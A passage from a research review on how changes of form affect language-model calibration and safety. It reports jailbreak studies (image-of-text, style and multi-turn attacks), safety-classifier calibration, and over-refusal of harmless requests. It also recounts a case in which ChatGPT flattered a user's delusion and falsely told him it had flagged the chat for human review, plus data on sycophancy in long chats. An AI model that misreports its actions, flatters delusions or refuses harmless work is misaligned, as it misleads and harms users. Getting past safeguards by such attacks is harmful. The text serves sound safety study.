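| Average error (points) | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

Models did worst with one flip per message, but they did not do best with everything in one message. Splitting the same text into turns can therefore change a model's probabilities, but the effect does not simply grow with the number of turns. Larger models were more consistent between the two versions but still poorly calibrated, because their probabilities were often too close to 0 or 1. All seven models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

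### Why accuracy survived

Accuracy fell sharply when Laban and colleagues split instructions over several turns, but not in the guessing games. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their games involve no complicated arithmetic. A likelier reason is that the dialogue doesn't include the model's earlier guesses. If the model guesses Jakarta after the first clue, it can't see that guess when it reads the second. In Laban and colleagues' tasks, the model's early answers stayed in the conversation and could mislead it.

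The clues are also easier to combine than the facts in the snowball problem, because each clue rules out some candidates and a model can apply them in any order.

Medical cases offer a way to check the role of early answers. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 1,035 cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models over several turns. In one version, the models saw the diagnostic question at the start and could answer whenever they thought they had enough information and revise the answer later. In another, they saw the question only in the last turn. The table shows two models' accuracy on the largest set of cases. One of them, Med42, is an open model tuned for medicine.

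| Model | Whole case at once | Question first, first answer | Question first, final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

Choosing a diagnosis usually takes little arithmetic, yet Med42 lost 18 points of accuracy when it could answer early. It lost only 7 when the question came last, as it does in the guessing games. This supports the explanation based on early answers, at least for weaker models. GPT-5-mini also answered early, but after it revised its answers, its accuracy was within a point of what it scored when given the whole case at once. Across all models and datasets, accuracy averaged 4.1 points lower when the question came last than when the whole case was given at once.

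### Confidence over turns in newer models

The models in the guessing games date from 2024, and newer ones can be much better calibrated on some tests. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and GPT-5 had 0.067, not far from a human tester's 0.053. Those figures do not show how confidence changes during a conversation, and developers publish little data that would. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the reports for major models released after GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metrics in any.

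In many studies of confidence over several turns, a user argues with the model or suggests an answer, which adds content. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) is the closest test of newer models without such pressure. Over five turns, each model answered a question and then responded to neutral requests, such as to elaborate or explain its reasoning. Stated confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It rose by 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither rise was statistically significant.

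This is weak evidence, because each model answered only 15 questions in this condition. Claude's drop came almost entirely from five open-ended questions, on which its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. These questions have no single correct answer, so the drop doesn't show whether calibration got better or worse. The study's ECE figures are also hard to trust. When Gemini answered the same questions in separate sessions, its reported ECE fell from 0.327 in the first to 0.005 in the second. The sessions shared no memory, so this drop probably comes from a measurement error.

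*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used older models but compared several measures in the same conversations. After Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions, the user asked it to answer again and to keep its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. Five right answers became wrong, and no wrong answers became right. Stated confidence fell by 0.10, token confidence rose by 0.14, and P(True) rose by only 0.007. Token confidence probably rose because an answer is easier to predict once it is in the conversation.

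The pattern varied between models. Stated confidence rose instead in Microsoft's Phi-4, and token confidence did not rise in Mistral 7B. P(True) changed by at most 0.03 in the four other models for which Tran measured it. P(True) was much less steady after the placebos in the city game, so its stability may depend on the kind of empty turn.

### Training the sufficiency question

Asking a model whether it has enough information works better when the model has been trained on how often its evidence leads to a right answer. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) asked four models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, whether they could answer with the information they had or should look for more. Unlike P(Sufficient), this question comes before the model has proposed an answer.

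Some of the test questions require three linked facts, each in its own paragraph. When the prompt included only the first two of these paragraphs, the untrained score was 0.71, although the model answered correctly 6% of the time. Every prompt contained three paragraphs, with irrelevant ones filling the gaps, except when the model saw the question alone, so the score reflected related material rather than length.

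The researchers trained a model by giving it different subsets of the evidence for the same question, sampling ten answers for each subset and using the share of correct answers as the target. This training lowered the score in the example from 0.71 to 0.16. Across all models and datasets, the Brier score fell by 20% to 60% and was 5% to 28% lower than with Platt scaling.

This experiment does not test structural shifts, because the evidence itself changes and confidence should change with it. A follow-up could give the trained models the same evidence as a dialogue and as a summary, and check whether their confidence stays the same whenever their accuracy does.

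## Harmful requests in an unfamiliar form

A model that refuses a typed request may comply when it receives the same request as a picture of text, in a rare language or with an added instruction about style. One explanation is that models can follow instructions in more forms than their safety training covers. Many companies also run a separate safety classifier that estimates the probability that a message is harmful. A change of form can make that estimate poorly calibrated too.

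### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is *mismatched generalization*. A model learns to read from an enormous range of text, then learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may understand an input that is unlike anything it learned to refuse.

The other reason is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and these goals can conflict in a single request. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request disguised as an educational question. The model may then detect the harm and still comply, whereas in mismatched generalization the unfamiliar form never triggers the model's learned refusal.

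The two explanations lead to different predictions. If mismatched generalization is the cause, rewriting the request in plain English should restore the refusal, and so should safety training with examples in the new form. A model that can't read a form at all should not comply with requests in it. More capable models could become vulnerable in new ways as they learn to read more forms, unless their safety training covers those forms too. Competing objectives can keep a model from refusing even when the form is familiar, so rewriting the request should help only if it removes whatever creates the conflict.

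Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, narrow the idea to inputs with the same meaning. They define a system as safe across two forms if a safe response to one guarantees a safe response to the other. This restriction excludes requests on subjects that safety training missed, because those differ in content.

### Typed text and images

Broomfield and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 500 harmful instructions, each given in three forms: typed text, one image of the text, and several images that each contained part of the text. The table shows how often the models engaged with the harmful instructions.

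| Model | Typed text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Typed text was the safest form for most of the models, but the most dangerous form varied by model. A developer who tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with single images would have found no problem.

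The researchers then tested a guardrail in which the model first restates the input as a plain English instruction without answering it. If the model refuses the restated version, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input. On the two image formats that had worked best against GPT-4o, the guardrail reduced the attack success rate from 44% to 6%. GPT-4o could therefore usually identify the request in an image and refuse it in plain English, as mismatched generalization predicts.

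Attacks using images of text succeeded 22% of the time in English but 9% in Welsh and Tamil. The models properly understood 3% of the Welsh and Tamil images, so these attacks probably failed more often because the models read the text poorly rather than because they were safer.

### Changes of format and style

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in their original form and then recast using eleven published techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

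Smaller models account for the whole increase. The three models with up to 31 billion parameters gave unsafe replies about 21 points more often when the requests were recast. The overall average rose by only 7.6 points, so the average for the five larger models must have stayed about the same or fallen slightly. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the recast requests than to the originals.

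These three models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the recast requests, or they may have learned to refuse the unusual form whatever it contains. Sending them harmless requests in the same forms would help to distinguish these explanations. Some of the techniques also give the model a role to play, so the comparison is only partly about form. In addition, the automated judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe.

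*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found a much larger drop in safe replies for a model without extra protection. The figures imply that 99.7% of its replies to the original requests were safe, while the average across the seven recast versions was 43%. The paper's average of 50% combines the two. Training the model to draft an answer and check it before replying raised the average for the recast versions to 99%. Some of these versions also add persuasion or come from a search for wording that gets an unsafe reply, so the whole drop can't be attributed to form alone.

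Even ordinary phrasing can make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) divided requests into a style instruction, such as "create a list of", and a topic, such as "healthy snacks". They took 2,134 harmful requests from existing benchmarks and compared how models responded to each full request and to its topic alone. Of 36 models released up to early 2025, 32 complied more often with the full requests. The effect had no significant correlation with a model's size or release date.

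The inputs in this comparison differ slightly in content. A bare topic contains no request, so a model might reply with a definition or a question. A list also requires specific items, which may make the answer more harmful. However, the effect persisted in a separate experiment with artificial style instructions.

Xiao and colleagues found better evidence about the cause in a further experiment, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for lists or poems. The model's compliance with harmful requests then rose sharply when those requests asked for the same style. It seems to have learned that requests in that style are usually fine to answer. Adding a few safety examples in the same style was the most effective way to prevent this. A form can therefore be very common in ordinary training but missing from safety training.

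*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm however the request is worded. It recommends that developers report how consistently a model behaves across equivalent versions of a request, alongside its usual test score. Even a perfect score on one version is limited evidence that the model reliably refuses that version. A model that complies with one request in 200, independently each time, has an even chance of refusing 138 in a row.

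### Refusals and the chat template

Chat software surrounds each user's message with a fixed set of markers, called a *chat template*, that show where the message ends and the reply begins. Users normally don't see these markers, but almost every conversation in a chat model's safety training includes them.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that refusals in six small open models depend heavily on the markers that follow a request. They ran a model on a harmful request and a harmless one of the same length, then copied its internal state from the harmless run into the harmful one, either at the request or at the markers. Copying the state at the markers did more to make the model comply, even though the input still contained the full harmful request.

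Some of this is expected because the markers come just before the reply, so information about the request has to reach them before the model produces its first word. A strong effect there does not by itself mean the model processed the request poorly. However, the researchers also found that common attacks disrupt the signs of harmfulness at these positions. Detectors trained on those positions could identify harmful content while the model was writing its reply, and using them to steer the model reduced successful attacks.

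*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses this dependence as a defence. Partway through a reply, it reinserts the markers that open an assistant's reply and reads the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless replies were easy to tell apart at these markers in several model families, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss, and the difference grew as the reply got longer.

This dependence could be a problem for services that let users bypass the usual template. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, warns about text-completion interfaces and features that let users write the start of a reply. One possible reason for the risk is that the template's markers are missing. Another is competing objectives, because a reply that has already begun pushes the model to continue it.

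### Safety classifiers under a change of form

A safety classifier labels a message safe or unsafe and gives a probability for that label. Unlike a refusal, this probability can be well or badly calibrated. A company might block messages the classifier rates as very likely harmful, allow those it rates as very likely safe, and send the rest to a person. If the probabilities are wrong, harmful messages can get through without review.

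*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine classifiers on twelve sets of prompts and replies. On ordinary inputs, average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 11% and 29%, and most classifiers were over-confident. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, on ordinary messages and in two unfamiliar settings, judging records of an AI agent's actions and applying a policy supplied with the input.

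| Classifier | ECE, ordinary inputs | ECE, recast or unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 6.5% | 43.4% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 6.5% | 7.9% |

UniGuard is a version of Qwen3Guard that Pham and colleagues trained on several forms of the same cases.

WildGuard's result on recast prompts is surprising because its labels there were mostly right. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 92.8%, so at least 86.6% of its labels were correct. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, over-confidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 13.4%. If the reported F1 score and ECE are both right, WildGuard was mainly under-confident on the recast prompts, although it was over-confident on ordinary ones. Using a temperature to lower its confidence for ordinary prompts would have made its calibration error on recast prompts worse.

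Qwen3Guard, by contrast, seems to have called almost everything safe, since its F1 score was only 10% on the agent records and 4% on one of the policy tests. A classifier that called everything safe with complete confidence would have an ECE equal to the share of unsafe cases, or 50% on a balanced test, and better probabilities alone would not make it useful.

Neither comparison uses the same cases in two forms. The agent records describe different events from the ordinary messages, and a new policy can change which label is correct. The increases in ECE therefore mix the effects of form and content.

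In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) came closer to holding content fixed by having six classifiers judge paraphrases of the same reply. One classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. When a classifier was confident a reply was safe, a paraphrase changed the label less than 1% of the time. When it was confident a reply was unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the label in 36% to 75% of cases.

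The second range is probably too high, because a small language model checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. In a test against human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the paper's standard for similarity, although a stricter confidence cutoff made it more accurate. One published example turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in. The two refusals in the previous paragraph are better evidence because both are clear.

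### Which recalibration helped

Liu and colleagues compared three corrections that don't require retraining. For temperature scaling, they used one small labelled set to choose a temperature for all the others. Contextual calibration, which needs no labels, divides out the probabilities a classifier gives to a blank input. Batch calibration removes a classifier's average preference over the whole test set. The table shows how many classifiers had a lower average ECE after each correction.

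| Correction | Judging prompts | Judging replies |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 4 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Contextual calibration | 5 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Batch Calibration | 0 of 6 | 5 of 9 |

Most of the improvements were small. For prompts, the average also includes the set used to choose the temperature. Without that set, temperature scaling helped only three of the six classifiers.

Contextual calibration can bias WildGuard toward labeling prompts unsafe. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, or odds of 199 to 1. Suppose it gives a harmless question a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Calibration divides 19 by 199, which leaves odds of about 1 to 10, so the corrected classifier labels the question unsafe. This bias looks like an improvement on a set of only harmful prompts, where WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. On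 a mixed set from OpenAI, its ECE rose from 34% to 59%.

These results come from ordinary inputs. Pham and colleagues compared corrections on the unfamiliar inputs. Their baseline was a version of UniGuard trained without its calibration step.

| Correction | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 18.5% |
| Contextual calibration | 15.3% |
| Thermometer | 10.2% |
| UniGuard's calibration training | 7.9% |

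Thermometer uses a small additional model to predict a suitable temperature for each task. UniGuard trains a classifier on 1,000 cases, each written in several forms (prompt, reply, conversation or record of agents' actions). The training moves the classifier's confidence on one form of a case towards the probability it gives the correct label on the other forms, with a larger penalty for over-confidence.

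In a test where uncertain cases were sent for review, the classifier decided 73% to 78% of cases itself with this training and 34% to 42% without it. But without it, the classifier scored higher on the smaller share of cases it kept. The comparison also favours methods that suit this training data, because the temperature and Thermometer were fitted to the same synthetic cases.

Pinneri and Louizos likewise found that training for consistent labels across paraphrases reduced ECE by up to 40%. Their claim that temperature scaling also makes labels more consistent is misleading, because temperature scaling never changes a label. It can only move replies between the confidence groups. For one classifier, the rate of label changes among uncertain replies fell from 50% to 3%, but this rate can fall when many replies with stable labels enter the uncertain group, even though the total number of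 label changes stays the same.

### One turn or several

Researchers often describe attacks spread over several turns as more dangerous than single messages. *M2S* (2025) cites success rates of over 70% for people attacking models over several turns, compared with single-digit rates for automated single-message attacks against strong defences. These attacks differ in who carries them out as well as in the number of turns, and a person can read each reply, adapt to it and try again.

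Retries alone can greatly raise the success rate of an attack. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. *MultiBreak* (2026) removes this advantage by allowing single messages and multi-turn conversations one attempt each, and still finds that the conversations succeed more often. But different methods generated the single messages and the conversations, so the difference could come from the quality of the prompts.

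Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much the limits and the judge matter in attacks over several turns. They ran five published attacks on 159 harmful tasks, first with the limits and judges of the original studies. They then set equal limits of ten exchanges in total and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only when three judges agreed. These are averages over the five attacks:

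| Target model | Original limits and judges | Equal limits | Three judges | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 68% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 37% | 23% | 15% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 69% | 50% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 56% | 42% | 32% |

The choice of judge affected the measured success rate even more than the limits did. For GPT-5, the two changes together lowered the rate by almost three quarters. Requiring agreement can only lower a success rate, so the last two columns may omit some real successes. The rates in those columns are still substantial, particularly for the older models.

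The remaining 15% for GPT-5 isn't the effect of using several turns, because every attack in the comparison used several turns and the equal limits still allowed retries. Adapting to replies also seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the part of the strongest attack that writes its messages with parts from other attacks, its success rate fell substantially. The two attacks that performed best overall both write each message in response to the conversation so far.

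Broomfield and colleagues' test of text prompts comes closest to isolating the effect of dividing a prompt over several turns. They sent the same text either in one message or divided over several, without rewriting it in response to the model's replies. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% of the time over several.

The average difference is small, but there are large individual differences in both directions. In one of the settings, a version of GPT-4 complied with 58% of the single messages but only 4% of the divided ones. For Claude 3 Opus, 42% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8% only in one message. The exact percentages match 5 and 1 out of 12, so the sample may have been small. Some of these differences may also come from randomness in the models' replies.

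Splitting a request over several turns is therefore not reliably more dangerous than sending it in one, if everything else stays the same. Much of the danger in realistic attacks probably comes from the attacker's chance to adapt and try again. A safety test should still include both forms, because a model that is safe in one can fail in the other.

### Harmless requests in unusual forms

A model can also refuse harmless requests because they look strange. Broomfield and colleagues put 90 everyday requests into the same kinds of image they had used for harmful requests. One Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of the everyday requests.

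Classifiers can make a similar mistake. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a blank reply, which cannot be harmful, and asked whether the reply was safe. The average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after a harmless prompt and 16% to 29% after a harmful one. The classifications depended partly on the user's message, although the task was to classify only the reply.

Calibration may also be worse on harmless messages that look dangerous. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard 0.6B on seven sets and found an average ECE of 16.6%, compared with 6.5% in the *UniGuard* paper. Four of the sets appear in both papers. If the classifier's ECE on those four was the same in both, its average on the other three must have been about 31%. These three sets contain many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The gap could also come from differences in how the papers calculate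 confidence.

Defences differ in how many harmless requests they block. These are the results for GPT-4o on Broomfield and colleagues' image prompts:

| Defence | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 13% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| Rewriting in plain English | 6% | 17% |

Nvidia's widely used NeMo Guardrails stopped nearly as many attacks as rewriting did but refused far more harmless requests. Rewriting prevented 38 successful attacks per 100 harmful requests and caused 4 extra refusals per 100 harmless ones. Even so, its extra refusals outnumber the attacks it prevents when there are more than about ten harmless requests for each harmful one, as there are in most products. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harm would be and how easily a user can ask again in plain text.

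## Long conversations with deployed chatbots

As an ordinary chat grows longer, its content changes too. The topic shifts, the user's state of mind may change, and the chatbot's own replies accumulate in its input. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and studies of real chat logs suggest the same. These other changes make it hard to tell how much of the weakening comes from length.

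### OpenAI's acknowledgement

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. The post includes no figures on how often this happens or after how many messages.

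OpenAI promised to make the safeguards work reliably in long conversations. It also said it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately in a new chat after someone has expressed suicidal intent in an earlier one.

The post also describes a problem that resembles poor calibration. Content that OpenAI's systems should have blocked sometimes got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds. Like temperature scaling, changing a threshold doesn't affect how the classifier ranks messages.

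### One user's million words

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses an extreme case, a long conversation between ChatGPT and a user named Allan Brooks. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to over a million words. Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025), and spent 300 hours on the conversation.

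ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. It urged him to alert government agencies. When he realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, and the reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

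Adler also ran part of the transcript through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

The case shows that a deployed chatbot can reinforce a delusion for weeks, and that existing tools could have detected it. It doesn't show how common this is, because Adler studied a conversation that he knew had gone badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is about 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Santa Clara University cites, but the estimate doesn't measure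 how often ChatGPT made things worse.

The classifier results also include no comparison with ordinary chats, which would show whether 85% is unusual, or between early and late messages, which would show whether agreement grew. If ChatGPT agreed as readily in the first hour as in the last, the conversation's length did not cause the agreement, although it did allow more time for the agreement to do harm.

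Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks break free of the delusion. This fits the idea that a model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, because Gemini had not written the earlier replies in this case. But Gemini is also a different model, and Brooks may have described his situation differently by then.

Adler recommends that companies nudge users to start new chats more often, and Laban and colleagues similarly advise starting a new chat when a task goes wrong. But a new chat also discards any warning signs the user has given.

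### What the companies changed and measured

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By late October, it had also added break reminders and built a test from long conversations that it expected its models to handle badly. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on this test.

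According to its GPT-5.1 documentation, OpenAI typically runs tests of this kind on very long conversations seeded with bad replies from older models. A failure could therefore come from the conversation's length or from the model imitating the bad replies.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. They preserve the warning signs without the old replies, which addresses the drawback of starting afresh. OpenAI also reported that its updates had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

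OpenAI did not give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative increase, the earlier rate was at most two thirds, because a 50% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. That would mean at least a third of the responses in that test were not the intended safe ones before the updates. The October figure of 95% comes from a different test, so the two figures do not show a trend.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 gives more detailed figures from tests in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies and tries to draw out unsafe ones. The scores are the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies.

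| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Newer models are not consistently safer. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of unsafe messages about self-harm rose from 2.3% to 14.4%. OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, so these rates don't describe typical use.

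A small difference in failure rate per reply can become a large one over a whole conversation. If failures were independent, GPT-5.4 would give ten replies about self-harm without an unsafe one 79% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol would do so 21% of the time. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures higher. The scores average over all of a model's replies, so they don't show whether replies later in a conversation were worse.

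OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, behaves more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

In December 2025, Anthropic published results for several kinds of test. The table shows how often three Claude models responded appropriately to messages about suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
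|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

All three models did worse over several turns than on single messages, but the tests use different scenarios and standards, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of turns. For example, the multi-turn test also measures whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

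In the last test, Claude continues a real conversation from the middle and treats the older model's replies as its own. Anthropic considers this harder because Claude tries to stay consistent with what came before. Opus 4.5 still scored higher on this test than on the ordinary multi-turn test, another sign that scores in different rows are not comparable.

Opus 4.5 did much worse at correcting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It changed course appropriately in 10% of older conversations, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

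### New users and new topics

A deployed model also encounters users and topics unlike those in its training data. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used only the first message of each conversation, so their results concern changes between conversations rather than within them.

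They created 192 shifts, in which a model trained on prompts from one period, user group or place had to answer prompts from another. They trained 81 models from three small open base models and 27 sets of prompts. For each shift, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of another model trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. The table gives averages over the three base models.

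| What changed | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival | Tied | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

Seegmiller and Preum report a "73% average loss", the average of the first column. This means that models lost 73% of comparisons on average, not that their accuracy or quality fell by 73%. A model whose answers were slightly worse every time would have a loss of 100%. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42% of comparisons, so the 44% loss over time reflects only a small disadvantage.

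A larger measured shift also doesn't always mean a larger loss. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss across user groups was twice as high. One likely reason is that, in the tests over time, the rival was trained on data from the same early months as the model, plus later ones. Another is that heavy users often reuse a template, so the rival may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

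The study shows that training on one group's requests transfers poorly to another's, but not how much of the loss comes from form, because form, topic and user all changed together. Later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, which is partly a change of form. But one published pair contrasts a request from Massachusetts for a comic story about a television series with a request from Paris for an explanation of a software pipeline. The second request is in French, although the researchers meant to keep only English prompts.

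### Length, earlier replies, topic and user

Replaying real conversations can separate some of the causes. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, reply at each turn. They scored each new reply but kept the original one in the conversation, so the user's messages were the same for every model, whatever it replied.

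The excerpts contained up to 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the two rates may cover partly different users. The added messages also introduce content, such as the user's history and the delusion itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

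The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the number of earlier messages from the effect of how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. With the earlier replies accounted for, another 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points each, with no clear effect on sycophancy. Something about a longer history therefore matters beyond the chatbot repeating its earlier behaviour, but it could be the length, the user's messages or the topic.

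The replays also show how selecting excerpts can exaggerate a problem. In these excerpts, 86.2% of the original replies, most of them by GPT-4o, were delusional. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the rate was 50.3%. The researchers had chosen excerpts that showed harmful behaviour, which favoured the occasions when GPT-4o had replied badly.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 users to estimate how much each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and how fast that effect fades. A user's delusional message has a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's own previous one, but the effect shrinks by 78% per turn, compared with 24% for the chatbot's own message. After two turns, the user's message multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by 1.3, while the chatbot's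 own message multiplies them by 2.1.

Added up over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was larger than its influence on the user, the user's influence on the chatbot, or the user's influence on themselves. However, these are patterns over time and don't prove causation. If a chat stays on a delusional topic for an hour, one delusional reply will predict the next even if the model's earlier words have no effect on its later ones.

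The topic of a conversation can itself affect how a model responds. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares conversations in which a user becomes increasingly distressed, with and without delusional beliefs. The level of distress is matched, so the comparison can isolate the effect of the delusional framing. In one pair, the model identified the risk and intervened in the version without delusions, but described self-harm as meaningful in the version with them.

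The user's influence is the hardest to isolate, because users decide how long a conversation lasts. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Long conversations can therefore be a result of problems as well as a cause. All 19 users in the study had reported harm or had family members who reported it, so the logs can't show how often long conversations go well.

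A stricter replay would put three histories of equal length before the same final message: the original conversation, the original with the chatbot's replies replaced by safe ones, and an unrelated, harmless conversation. If the unrelated conversation weakened the safeguards as much as the original did, length would be enough to explain the failure. If only the original weakened them, the chatbot's earlier replies would be the more likely cause.

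## Why form moves confidence, and which repairs carry over

A change of form may affect language models for three main reasons. Models may mix form and meaning in their internal representations. Long or oddly arranged inputs may be rare in training. Confidence may also move because it comes from probabilities that depend on all the preceding text. These explanations are compatible, but the first favours training that acts on the representations, the second favours more varied training data, and the third favours a better way to compute the score.

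### Form and meaning in one representation

Each layer of a language model turns every token in the prompt into a long list of numbers. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how these lists change when only the formatting changes. They wrote each question in eight formats by varying three details: a space before labels such as "Question", capital letters in the label, and a space after the colon. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer in all eight formats.

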